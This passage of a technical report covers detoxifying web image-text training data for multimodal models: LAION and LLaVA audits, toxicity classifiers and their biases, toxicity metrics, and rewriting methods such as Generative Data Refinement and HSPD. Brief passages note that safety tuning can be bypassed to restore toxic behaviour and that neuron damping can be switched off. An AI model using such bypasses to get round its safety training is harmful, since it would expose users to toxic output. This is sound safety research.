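# Training large multimodal models on detoxified synthetic data

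## What detoxified synthetic data is and where it enters training

Large multimodal models are AI systems that take in or produce both images and text. Developers train them on very large collections of image-text pairs, mostly from the public web, and some pairs contain hate, sexual material or violence. Detoxified synthetic data is one proposed remedy. A generative model rewrites the offending text, makes a substitute image or produces a new example, and developers train on that output instead of the original or alongside it. They hope the resulting model will do less harm and keep its abilities.

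*Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) uses "synthetic data" for output sampled from a generative model, and calls it "grounded" when the model produces each item from a real one. The survey *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also counts data that a model has only checked or curated, so a filtered set of real photographs could be synthetic. The narrower definition is more useful for this subject because it distinguishes deleting bad examples from generating better ones.

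*Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues, 2025) describes toxicity as harmful or offensive content that may emerge from biases or aggressive language in training data, a definition that would be hard to apply to any one picture. In practice, the study relied on classifiers. LlavaGuard checks images against nine policy categories, including hate, animal cruelty and disasters, and Toxic-BERT checks captions for threats, obscenity and identity-based hate. LlavaGuard might flag a photograph of a flood even if Toxic-BERT finds nothing toxic in its caption. The number of examples counted as toxic therefore depends on the policy used.

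### Three kinds of model

A web page might pair a photograph of a cyclist making a rude gesture at a driver with the caption "Idiot cyclist, they're all the same". Both the photograph and the caption are mildly toxic, and what a model learns from the pair depends on which of the two it has to produce.

Contrastive models produce neither. The best known, OpenAI's CLIP, has one encoder for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space the two encoders share. Training pulls the vectors of a matching image and caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measures how close they are and reaches 1 when they point the same way. The trained model can search images by description or pick the best label for a photograph. Training on the cyclist pair would teach it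 to place insults near pictures of cyclists.

A second kind of model reads images and answers in text. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, describe the usual design. A vision encoder, often CLIP or a relative, turns the picture into vectors; a small connector network translates these into the form that a language model uses for words; and the language model writes the reply. With $v$ for the image tokens, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the reply, training maximises

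$$P(y_0,\dots,y_n \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=0}^{n} P(y_i \mid v, x, y_0,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

The training loss is calculated only on the reply, so this model is trained to write the insult, while the image of the rude gesture serves only as input.

A text-to-image generator reverses the roles of text and image, taking text as input and producing an image. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes three parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into features, an autoencoder that compresses images into a compact code and expands them again, and a diffusion model, the generative backbone, that learns to turn random noise into such a code, guided by the prompt. The generator learns to draw the gesture and to treat "idiot" in a prompt as a cue for drawing cyclists.

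Some newer models both caption and generate images. *NextFlow* (2026) added image codes to a language model's vocabulary and used 10 million image-text pairs in both directions. In that kind of training, the image and the text in the cyclist pair are both targets.

### Where toxic material enters

Developers assemble most of these systems in stages, often from parts that others have trained. Each part is first pretrained separately. The language model learns from web text, and the vision encoder usually learns from web images with captions. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an early study of toxic output from text-only models, found non-negligible amounts of toxic and abusive text in pretraining corpora. Toxic image-caption pairs reach a CLIP-style encoder in the same way. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) cite a unit inside one version of CLIP as a sign that its training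 data contained pornography. A developer who downloads such an encoder and cleans only the later data inherits whatever the encoder learned.

Replacing data at this stage is a large undertaking. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues generated more than 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of rewritten web text for a text-only model with 1.7 billion parameters. *PolyGen* (2026) describes image-text pretraining in which generators supply all the pictures and captions, partly to avoid toxic and non-consensual web content.

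In the next stage, image-text alignment, the connector learns from images and captions to translate image features into the language model's word space. *V-GIFT* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which the vision encoder stays frozen, and Shapourian and colleagues say the language model usually does too. Kanjula and colleagues audited the 558,000 image-caption pairs used for this stage in LLaVA, a widely copied image-reading model, and removed 7,531 toxic pairs, about 1.3%. They did not train a model on the remainder, so their audit doesn't show whether the toxic pairs did any damage. The damage may have been small, because there were so few of these pairs and only the connector learned from them. A developer who wanted to keep those images could use a captioning model to write new captions for them.

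Instruction tuning then trains the connector and language model, or the whole system, on questions about images paired with suitable answers. Generative models already write much of this data. Shapourian and colleagues note that many competitive open models rely heavily on synthetic data from closed ones. Toxic content can come with the images or from the model that writes the answers. If it comes from the model, the developer can change the model's instructions and regenerate the answers.

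In safety tuning, developers deliberately include harmful material alongside the response they want. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a synthetic-style preference dataset for image-reading models, pairs one question with two images, one that makes the question safe to answer and one that makes it unsafe, so the model has to use the image to decide whether to answer.

Text-to-image generators have a shorter training sequence. Qwen-Image uses a finished image-reading model, kept frozen, as its text encoder, so toxic associations can enter through that model as well as through the image-text pairs that train the backbone. Its developers applied a filter for sexual, violent and offensive content at the first of seven data stages. In native multimodal pretraining, an image-reading model trains on images while it is still learning language. This design has no small alignment set that can be cleaned separately,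 so the developer has to deal with toxic pairs at full pretraining scale.

### Five options for a toxic pair

For the cyclist pair, the options look like this.

| Option | Image in the training set | Text in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pair | None | None |
| Rewrite the caption | The original photograph | "A cyclist gestures at a driver at a junction" |
| Replace the image | A generated picture of the cyclist waiting beside the car | "A cyclist waits beside a car at a junction" |
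| Generate a new pair | A generated street scene based on no particular photograph | "Cyclists and cars share a wet street" |
| Add a safe response | The original photograph | A request to mock the cyclist, and a reply that describes the quarrel but declines to insult anyone |

Removing unsafe data is the most common method at the pretraining stage, according to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026). The total reduction in a dataset can overstate how much was removed for safety. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) cut 2.9 billion raw pairs to 103.8 million for training image generators, but nearly all were removed for low resolution or poor aesthetic scores. The safety filters removed about 2.5 million images, 2.1% of those that reached them.

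Developers of image generators routinely rewrite captions, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. Web captions are short and often wrong, so Aubin and colleagues had four models write new descriptions of their images, and *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) reports re-captioning every image from two web collections, LAION-2B and COYO-700M. A neutral description of the cyclist would replace the insult even if nobody had noticed it. But the Nemotron developers also kept original captions that matched their images well, and the Qwen-Image developers kept some because they name plants and cartoon characters that captioning models miss. Toxic wording that gets past the filters can remain in those captions.

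Generated images are more contentious. Aubin and colleagues added 13.8 million of them, instructed a language model to remove unsafe content from the prompts, and applied the same safety filters to the resulting images as to the real photographs. Many prompts came from captions of real images, so replacing an image and generating a new image-text pair are hard to distinguish in practice. The Qwen-Image developers excluded images from other AI models, arguing that they introduce visual artifacts, biases and hallucinations.

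The safe-response option keeps the original material and adds text that teaches the model how to respond to it. Maini and colleagues did this for a text-only model with RefuseWeb, a dataset of dialogues made from harmful web pages, in which an assistant declines a request and explains why.

### Why act on the data

If developers leave the data alone and try to train the harm out afterwards, they may suppress toxic behaviour without removing what produces it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) reduced the toxicity of GPT2-medium, a small text-only model, with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They then examined the model's internal workings and found that the toxic capabilities from pretraining were still present, but the tuned model bypassed them. They restored the toxic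 behaviour with a simple method.

Maini and colleagues summarize the point as "alignment is not unlearning", and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, repeats the description of safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around existing capabilities. Lee and colleagues provide direct evidence, but it comes from one small text-only model and may not apply to large multimodal models.

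Detoxifying the model itself has a similar problem. *SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) damped toxicity-related neurons in image-reading models and cut average harmful rates from 45.0% to 4.5%. But the method updates no parameters, so what the models learned stays in their weights, and anyone who can switch off the damping should get the old behaviour back.

A model that is never trained on harmful material may not recognise it, which is also a reason to doubt the whole approach. This concern applies most to removal, because some kinds of rewriting, and examples of safe responses, still teach the model that the harmful thing exists. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that some toxic pretraining data made text-only models easier to detoxify later. *Beyond Safe Data* shows that a clean corpus does not guarantee a safe model either. In a controlled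 synthetic environment, text-only models combined what they had learned from entirely safe data into unsafe behaviour.

### How the approach arose

Much of the concern about web image-text data developed around LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open indexes of image links and captions. Birhane and colleagues audited LAION-400M in 2021. Its makers had drawn about 414 million pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and dropped pairs with a CLIP similarity below 0.3. Searches for ordinary words such as "aunty" returned pornography. Of the 34,516 captions containing "Desi", a word for South Asian people, 34% had a term from the auditors' list of sexual and offensive words in the caption or web address. The dataset's own label rated most of those pairs unlikely to be unsafe. The 34% may be too high because the list was crude and included words such as "hot" and "adult". LAION's makers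 estimated that another billion pairs would cost $5,000, but the auditors stressed that cleaning them would be slow and distressing work.

A follow-up study, *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), tested whether the share of abusive captions fell as the dataset grew, using samples from LAION-400M and its larger successor, LAION-2B. A classifier flagged 0.298% of the sampled captions from LAION-400M as hateful, targeted or aggressive, and 0.344% of those from LAION-2B, an increase of about 12% even after allowing for sampling error. The LAION-2B share is small but amounts to roughly 8 million captions. Some of the abusive captions accompanied inoffensive images, so a filter that checks only images would miss them.

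In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, a set of 5.8 billion image-text pairs used in training the image generator Stable Diffusion. Fortune (2023) put the number of suspected images at more than 3,200. LAION withdrew the dataset at once. It later found 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford researcher, though it thought many of the links were dead (LAION, 2024). In August 2024 it released a revision, Re-LAION-5B. The stricter version drops 176 million pairs, about 3% of the original, to remove most sexual and other unsafe imagery. LAION data is still in use, and in 2026 Aubin and colleagues took 46 million images from the stricter version.

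The rewriting techniques came from work on text. Jiang and colleagues cite systems from 2021 onwards that used language models to reword toxic text while keeping its meaning. Those systems relied on specialised models or classifiers trained on toxic datasets. Jiang and colleagues showed that a general-purpose language model could reword toxic text from a prompt, and applied this method to training data. By then, synthetic captions and instructions were becoming common in multimodal training, so many developers already had a generative model rewriting their data and could prompt it to remove toxicity as well.

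### Privacy, bias and dangerous knowledge

The LAION audits covered several problems that need different treatment, including privacy. A polite caption that gives somebody's home address can pass every toxicity test. LAION removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing children's private information, although none led to illegal material. Jiang and colleagues treat anonymisation and detoxification as separate tasks, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise lists scrubbing personal information alongside filtering sexual and other unsafe content.

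Bias concerns who appears in the data and how. A dataset with every slur removed could still contain hardly any pictures of women as executives. In their 2021 audit, Birhane and colleagues gave CLIP a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. It scored 0.28 against a caption describing her as an astronaut and 0.31 against one describing her as a smiling housewife, so LAION's cut-off of 0.3 would have kept only the second. They chose this example as an illustration, and it does not show how often this happens. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) studies more broadly how CLIP filtering changes demographic representation. Detoxification can make bias worse, since filters may also discard the languages and identities of marginalised groups, as Birhane and colleagues warned in 2023. *PolyGen* acknowledges that generators may reproduce the biases of their own training data, so generated replacements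 may not fix the problem.

Dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, can be civil in tone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts an experiment in which text-only models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on data filtered to remove such knowledge, still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of biothreat material. This success is unlikely to extend to toxicity, because a model can do without a laboratory protocol but needs most of the words in an insult for other purposes. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports poor results from adapting a knowledge-erasing method to toxicity, which appears to be spread across a language model's layers.

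## Finding and measuring toxic content in images, captions and outputs

Developers can rewrite or replace only the toxic image-caption pairs they find. Web datasets are too large to search by hand, so developers use classifiers to find these pairs. They often use similar classifiers to score the trained model's text and images for toxicity. A classifier's mistakes can therefore distort both the training data and the evaluation of the finished model.

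### How text classifiers reach a verdict

Toxic-BERT is the original classifier in *Detoxify*, a free library of text classifiers from the content-moderation company Unitary. Unitary trained this small language model on Wikipedia comments. It scores any text from 0 to 1 on each of six labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. The toxicity labels in the training data combine ratings from up to ten people, on a scale that refers to how likely a comment is to make someone leave a discussion. Developers who run Toxic-BERT on image captions are therefore using a classifier designed for comment threads.

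Turning a classifier's score into a toxic or non-toxic label requires a threshold. Suppose Toxic-BERT gave "Idiot cyclist, they're all the same" a score of 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the caption, but a threshold of 0.8 would not. Raising the threshold usually improves precision, the share of flagged examples that really are toxic, but lowers recall, the share of toxic examples that the classifier flags.

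The other widely used text classifier is Perspective API, an online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 29 that used it to filter pretraining data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Perspective also returns scores between 0 and 1, which are easy to misread as probabilities. Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset half toxic and half not, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that four in five such captions on the web are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues also report that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation.

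Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw will end the service after 31 December and offers no migration support, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February. Detoxify remains available but is ageing. The latest model updates listed in its project notes on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, date from autumn 2021, though the catalogue shows a change to the project's files in January 2026. Developers can keep their own copy of Toxic-BERT, which they never could with Perspective. They should record which copy they used, because Unitary warns that the models on Hugging Face give different results from the Detoxify library.

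### How LlavaGuard judges an image

Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, fine-tuned two image-reading models, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, to act as image classifiers. LlavaGuard takes an image and a written policy as input. It returns a rating of safe or unsafe, a category, and a short rationale. The default policy has nine categories:

1. hate, humiliation and harassment
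2. violence, harm or cruelty
3. sexual content
4. nudity
5. criminal planning
6. weapons or substance abuse
7. self-harm
8. animal cruelty
9. disasters or emergencies

For each category, the policy lists what an image should not contain and what it may contain. The disaster category excludes pictures of people killed or hurt in a disaster but permits respectful news coverage, so a photograph of a flooded street would probably pass if nobody in it were suffering. The substance category excludes the promotion of alcohol, and in one sample rationale, a picture of a person holding a bottle is rated unsafe.

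Developers can edit LlavaGuard's policy. To teach the models to follow such edits, Helff and colleagues took unsafe training images, added a statement to the policy allowing the relevant category, and changed the correct answer to "safe". LlavaGuard gives a rating rather than a score, so developers control what it flags largely through the wording of the policy, as they would with a threshold for text.

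On a test set balanced across ratings and categories, the larger model caught 91.4% of the unsafe images, and 88.0% of the images it flagged were unsafe. Helff and colleagues also showed human reviewers the model's ratings of images from several other datasets, and the reviewers agreed with 88% of them.

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a later version of LlavaGuard with other safety classifiers, including new models trained for the paper. It used F1, which combines precision and recall into one score out of 100. LlavaGuard averaged 56.4 over seven image-and-text tasks, and the largest of the new models averaged 79.7. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LlavaGuard, because Helff and colleagues built it to judge images and some of the tasks involve judging a user's request or a model's reply. On its own test set, LlavaGuard still had the highest F1, 75.6, while Llama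 Guard 4, a widely used classifier from Meta, scored 18.3. On the image portion of a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, LlavaGuard scored 50.1 and their model scored 73.5, but that benchmark came from the same pipeline as their training data. LlavaGuard still looks like a reasonable choice for auditing images, though not for judging conversations.

Even the figures for LlavaGuard's own test set are hard to compare. Helff and colleagues published precision and recall that imply an F1 of about 90, while Wang and colleagues measured 75.6. The two teams may have used different versions of the test set or different prompts.

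Newer classifiers put more emphasis on applying the developer's own policy. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a model that checks content against each rule in turn. When the rules changed from case to case, the model was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for a general image-reading model. At that error rate, developers who write their own definition of toxicity should check a sample of the results by hand.

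### The LLaVA audit

Kanjula and colleagues used both kinds of classifier on the 558,000 image-caption pairs that train LLaVA's connector. LlavaGuard flagged 7,600 images. They passed its written output for those images to Command R+, a language model from Cohere, which confirmed 7,111 as unsafe. Toxic-BERT flagged 892 captions with a confidence above 80%. Together, the confirmed images and flagged captions covered the 7,531 pairs they removed.

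Since 7,111 and 892 add up to more than 7,531, some pairs had both a flagged image and a flagged caption:

$$7{,}111 + 892 - 7{,}531 = 472$$

The rest of the breakdown follows from that overlap.

| | Caption flagged | Caption not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Image flagged** | 472 | 6,639 |
| **Image not flagged** | 420 | 550,469 |

The 7,531 removed pairs make up about 1.35% of the 558,000 pairs in the dataset. This is its contamination rate, the share of examples that a given set of classifiers labels unsafe. Both the image and the caption were flagged in 472 pairs, compared with about 11 expected if the two were unrelated, so toxic captions tend to accompany toxic images. Checking only captions would still have missed 6,639 of the 7,111 flagged images.

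The language-model check was limited because Command R+ worked from LlavaGuard's description of each image. It could detect a rationale that didn't support the rating, but not a description that misrepresented the image. It also received only flagged images, so it could remove false alarms but not recover any toxic images that LlavaGuard had missed. Kanjula and colleagues left the accuracy of the cleaned dataset for future work and trained no model on it. Their figures show what the classifiers flagged, and the true amount of toxic material could be higher or lower.

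### Why rare toxicity produces false alarms

When toxic pairs are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a dataset of one million pairs contains 5,000 toxic ones (0.5%), and a classifier catches 90% of the toxic pairs but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 4,500 toxic pairs and 19,900 harmless ones, so about 82% of its flags are wrong.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of pairs that are toxic, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of harmless pairs that the classifier flags), then

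$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same classifier would have a precision of about 98% on a test set that was half toxic, so precision on a balanced test set is a poor predictor of precision on web data.

False-positive rates also differ between datasets. Helff and colleagues' published results imply that LlavaGuard wrongly flagged nearly 10% of the safe images in its test set. At that rate it would have flagged more than 50,000 harmless images in the LLaVA data, but it flagged only 7,600 images in total. This is probably because the test set drew heavily on a database of morally charged photographs, while most web images are far from the boundary between safe and unsafe. Even so, a false-positive rate of 1% on the LLaVA images would mean about 5,600 wrong flags, nearly three quarters of the total. Estimating how many flags were right would require human labels for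 a sample of the flagged images.

How much these false positives matter depends on what the developer does with the flagged pairs. In the invented example, deleting them would remove about 2.4% of the data, most of it harmless. Rewriting their captions would keep the images, and a faithful rewrite of a harmless caption should do little damage.

Some published safety scores hide false positives, because a classifier can do well on harmful examples by flagging nearly everything. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that handle several kinds of media, a small general-purpose model scored 80.3 out of 100 for safety but only 34.5 for utility. Its utility score was the lowest of any model because it labelled many harmless inputs as harmful.

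### Harm that appears only in combination

Some image-caption pairs are harmful even though neither the image nor the caption is harmful alone. For example, a caption about telling jokes and a photograph of mourners are each harmless, but together they can mock the dead. Classifiers that check the image and caption separately would pass both. The LLaVA audit checked them separately, so its 1.35% figure probably leaves out most pairs of this kind.

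Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldVLM*, call this multimodal implicit toxicity and describe five ways in which it arises:

- **Semantic drift:** the image changes what a word refers to, as when "odd clothing" appears beside ethnic dress.
- **Contextualisation:** the setting makes ordinary behaviour offensive, as with the jokes and the mourners.
- **Metaphor:** a symbol carries the insult, such as a picture of clowns that expresses contempt.
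- **Implication:** the combination suggests a harmful intention, as when "follow someone" appears with a shadowy figure.
- **Knowledge:** the offence depends on cultural knowledge, as with chrysanthemums, a mourning flower in some cultures, at a wedding.

Cui and colleagues built a dataset of 2,100 examples, half of them statements like those in social media posts and half prompts for an image-reading model. About 600 came from existing collections. For each of the others, OpenAI's GPT-4o generated a harmful scenario and split it into a harmless text and a harmless image description, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 turned into an image. GPT-4o then checked that the text and image were each safe alone but still conveyed the harm together, and human annotators reviewed the results.

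ShieldVLM, an image-reading model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on part of this dataset along with safe examples. Before giving a verdict, it writes an analysis of the text and image separately, then of what they imply together, and finally of whether the combination breaks a written guideline.

The statements are the closest match to captioned training images. On a test set in which half of the statements were toxic, the models' accuracy was as follows.

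| Model | Accuracy on implicitly toxic and safe statements |
|---|---|
| ShieldVLM | 89.05% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.09% |
| GPT-4o | 74.94% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 50.12% |

When toxicity came from the combination of an image and text, OpenAI Moderation, a classification service that accepts both, did no better than labeling everything safe. It scored 81.16% on explicitly toxic statements, so the combination caused the failure. ShieldVLM scored 91.19% on prompts but only 74.8% on dialogues, where it also had to judge a model's reply.

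These results may overstate ShieldVLM's accuracy. The safe statements in its training data came from MS-COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs, while nearly all the toxic ones used generated images. A model could score well partly by telling the two sources apart. Cui and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained ShieldVLM to give a verdict without any analysis. Its accuracy on implicit toxicity barely fell, from 85.0% to 84.2%, but its accuracy on explicit toxicity from other datasets fell from 89.2% to 83.7%. They suspect that the model had learned superficial patterns.

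The competing models in that comparison also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer general models may do better. *SingGuard* now includes such cases in both its training data and benchmark. Using such a model on pretraining data would still be difficult. Harmful combinations are presumably rare, so false alarms would far outnumber real cases, and generating a written analysis for every pair would take a lot of compute.

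### Dialects and the speech of minority groups

Classifiers' mistakes also affect some groups more than others. Hartmann and colleagues review the evidence, most of which comes from text classifiers between 2018 and 2021. Jigsaw's own early tests found that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic merely because it named an identity. Later studies found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs. Academic classifiers also over-flagged African-American English. Perspective underrated some abuse too. In 2021 it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

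Jigsaw has since retrained Perspective, so those scores are out of date, but the problem may remain. Hartmann and colleagues also cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which Perspective labelled replies to hate speech as hateful, missed hate against marginalised groups, and rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Outsiders can measure these disparities but can't trace their cause, because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were.

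Toxic-BERT has a similar weakness. Unitary warns that the model is likely to label any comment containing swear words as toxic, whatever the author's tone or intent, and that this could disadvantage vulnerable minorities. Unitary also offers a model trained to reduce bias around mentions of identity, but the LLaVA auditors used the original.

Deleting flagged text therefore removes a disproportionate share of these groups' speech, which is the risk Birhane and colleagues raised. Rewriting the text would keep each example but might still replace the dialect with standard English.

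### Measuring what a trained model produces

A language model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so researchers sample several continuations of each prompt. *RealToxicityPrompts* introduced the two usual measures for text-only models. Let $s_{ij}$ be the toxicity score of continuation $j$ for prompt $i$, with $N$ prompts and $k$ continuations each. Expected maximum toxicity is the average, over prompts, of the worst score:

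$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{1 \le j \le k} s_{ij}$$

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation reaches the threshold $t$:

$$\text{TP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} s_{ij} \ge t\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *RealToxicityPrompts* used 25 continuations and a threshold of 0.5. The following invented example uses three prompts with three continuations each.

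| Prompt | Scores of the three continuations | Worst score | Reaches 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes |
| B | 0.05, 0.15, 0.45 | 0.45 | No |
| C | 0.30, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.60 + 0.45 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.65. Toxicity probability is 2/3, or about 67%, even though only three of the nine continuations were toxic. With a threshold of 0.7, toxicity probability would fall to 33%, but expected maximum toxicity would stay the same.

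Both measures rise with the number of continuations, as *Aya Model* (2024) points out. If each continuation had a 3% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be $1 - 0.97^{25}$, or about 53%. The five models in *RealToxicityPrompts* had toxicity probabilities near or above 50% even on harmless prompts, but most of their individual continuations could still have been clean.

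Papers do not always describe these measures correctly. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84 and a toxicity probability of 98.41% for Gemma 7B, a text-only model, on toxic prompts. It describes the second figure as an average score, but an average score can't exceed the average of each prompt's highest score. The 98.41% is probably the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic output, which is the usual definition of toxicity probability.

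Toxicity scores depend as much on the classifier as on the formula. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* data with a later version of Perspective. According to Hartmann and colleagues, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Jigsaw had retrained the classifier without publishing version numbers. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat the older measurements, but Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed reference.

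Using one classifier both to filter the training data and to grade the trained model is risky. If the classifier misses a type of insult, the insult stays in the data, the model learns it, and the test doesn't detect it. Developers can reduce this risk by grading with a different classifier and a sample of human labels.

For image generators, researchers classify the generated images instead. Helff and colleagues generated ten images for each of about 1,100 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and LlavaGuard classified 20% of the images as unsafe. This figure is a share of all images, so it is not comparable with toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic output.

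Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, so a model that complies with 30 out of 200 has a rate of 15%. The judge of whether a reply complies is usually a safety classifier, and judges disagree on both text and images. Wang and colleagues ran three safety classifiers on replies from existing benchmarks and compared the verdicts with the benchmarks' own labels. The labels were "unsafe" for 96.6% of the replies that all three classifiers rated unsafe and for 6.6% of those that all three rated safe. Where the classifiers were most evenly divided, the labels split almost equally, so the choice of judge could change the result considerably for borderline replies.

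A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, since the measure covers only harmful requests. Researchers need a separate set of harmless requests to detect over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

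## Rewriting toxic text while keeping its meaning

After a classifier flags a caption or web page as toxic, a developer can reword it with a language model instead of deleting it. The rewrite should remove the toxicity and keep the meaning, but these two aims often conflict. Nearly all research on this problem uses text-only models, so it applies most directly to the captions, instructions and web text in a multimodal training set, and to the language model inside a large multimodal model.

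### Generative Data Refinement

Jiang and colleagues, who did their work at Google DeepMind, treat the task as a search for the smallest sufficient change. Let $x_i$ be an original example, $h$ a test that returns 1 if a text meets the criterion (here, being non-toxic) and 0 if it does not, and $\Delta$ a distance between two texts. The rewriting process should produce a $y_i$ such that

$$h(y_i) = 1 \quad \text{with } \Delta(x_i, y_i) \text{ as small as possible}$$

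If an example already passes the test, the best rewrite is the original, because its distance is zero. So in theory, a harmless caption that a classifier flags by mistake should stay unchanged.

In practice, Jiang and colleagues used a prompt to handle both the test and the distance. They told Gemini Pro 1.5 to list any true facts in the text, turn each fact into a question and answer, and then rewrite the text in a neutral form. They also told it to keep as much of the original detail and colloquial flavour as possible, and not to add opinions or judgements.

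They tried this on /pol/, a 4chan discussion board notorious for racist and sexist posts, taking one message and a reply to it from each of 100,000 threads. Perspective API gave the original messages a mean toxicity score of 0.19 and the rewritten ones 0.13. They also had Gemini, the model that did the rewriting, invent 100,000 conversations from scratch. These averaged 0.14, so by this measure the rewritten messages were about as clean as the invented ones. The means don't show how many highly toxic messages remained after rewriting.

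To test whether the rewrites kept the facts, they fine-tuned a smaller model, Flash 8B, on the rewritten messages and quizzed it on 5,000 of the extracted questions. It answered 92% correctly, more than it had before fine-tuning. The quiz is easy because the same prompt produced the questions and the rewrites, so any fact that Gemini overlooked never became a question. Some questions, such as which restaurant has a "Grand Slam" menu, also need no knowledge of the threads.

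The diversity results are more convincing. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each dataset and measured how much the average pair overlapped in two-word sequences. The overlap score was 0.0037 for the original messages, 0.0038 for the rewritten ones and 0.012 for the invented conversations. The invented conversations overlapped about three times as much, even though the prompt specified creative and unpredictable topics. This difference is the main argument for grounding synthetic data in real examples.

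Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a whole dataset takes, at worst, roughly a third of the computation of a full training run on the same data. Writing a token takes one forward pass through the network, while training on it takes a forward and a backward pass, which together require about three times as much computation. The estimate assumes a rewriter about as large as the model being trained. A smaller one may be enough, since Flash 8B, after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, beat Gemini Pro 1.5 at removing personal information, though Jiang and colleagues did not repeat that experiment for toxicity. Rewriting only flagged examples would save far more computation. At the 1.35% contamination rate found in the LLaVA audit, the rewriting itself would take less than half a percent of the computation of a training run.

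In their introduction, Jiang and colleagues write that models can learn from refined data "without leaking private or toxic content in their outputs". They tested this for privacy, and the model trained on anonymised data answered none of the questions about private facts correctly. For toxicity, they scored the dataset but not the trained model's outputs, which is an important omission. Their results show that a rewriter can clean a very toxic dataset and keep much of its information, but they don't show whether a model trained on the cleaned data writes less toxic text.

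### How HSPD rewrites a sentence

*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the trained model. Its method, Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification (HSPD), prompts a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to rewrite harmful text as "legal and reasonable content that conforms to human values". It also checks each word and selects among the finished rewrites.

The check on words relies on a model that is toxic on purpose. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a dataset of hate speech, so that it gives abusive words a high probability. Whenever the rewriter is about to produce a token, HSPD compares the two models' probabilities for what comes next and calculates a distance $\delta$ between them. It converts the distance into a strength between 0 and 1:

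$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}$$

When the two models agree, $\alpha$ is close to 0 and HSPD changes little. When they diverge, it penalises more tokens, and penalises each of them more heavily. It selects the tokens whose probability is highest in the toxic model relative to the rewriter, up to half the vocabulary. For each selected token $i$, it lowers the rewriter's score (the raw number that the model converts into a probability) by a share of the toxic model's score:

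$$s'_i = s_i - \alpha\,|s_i^{\text{toxic}}|$$

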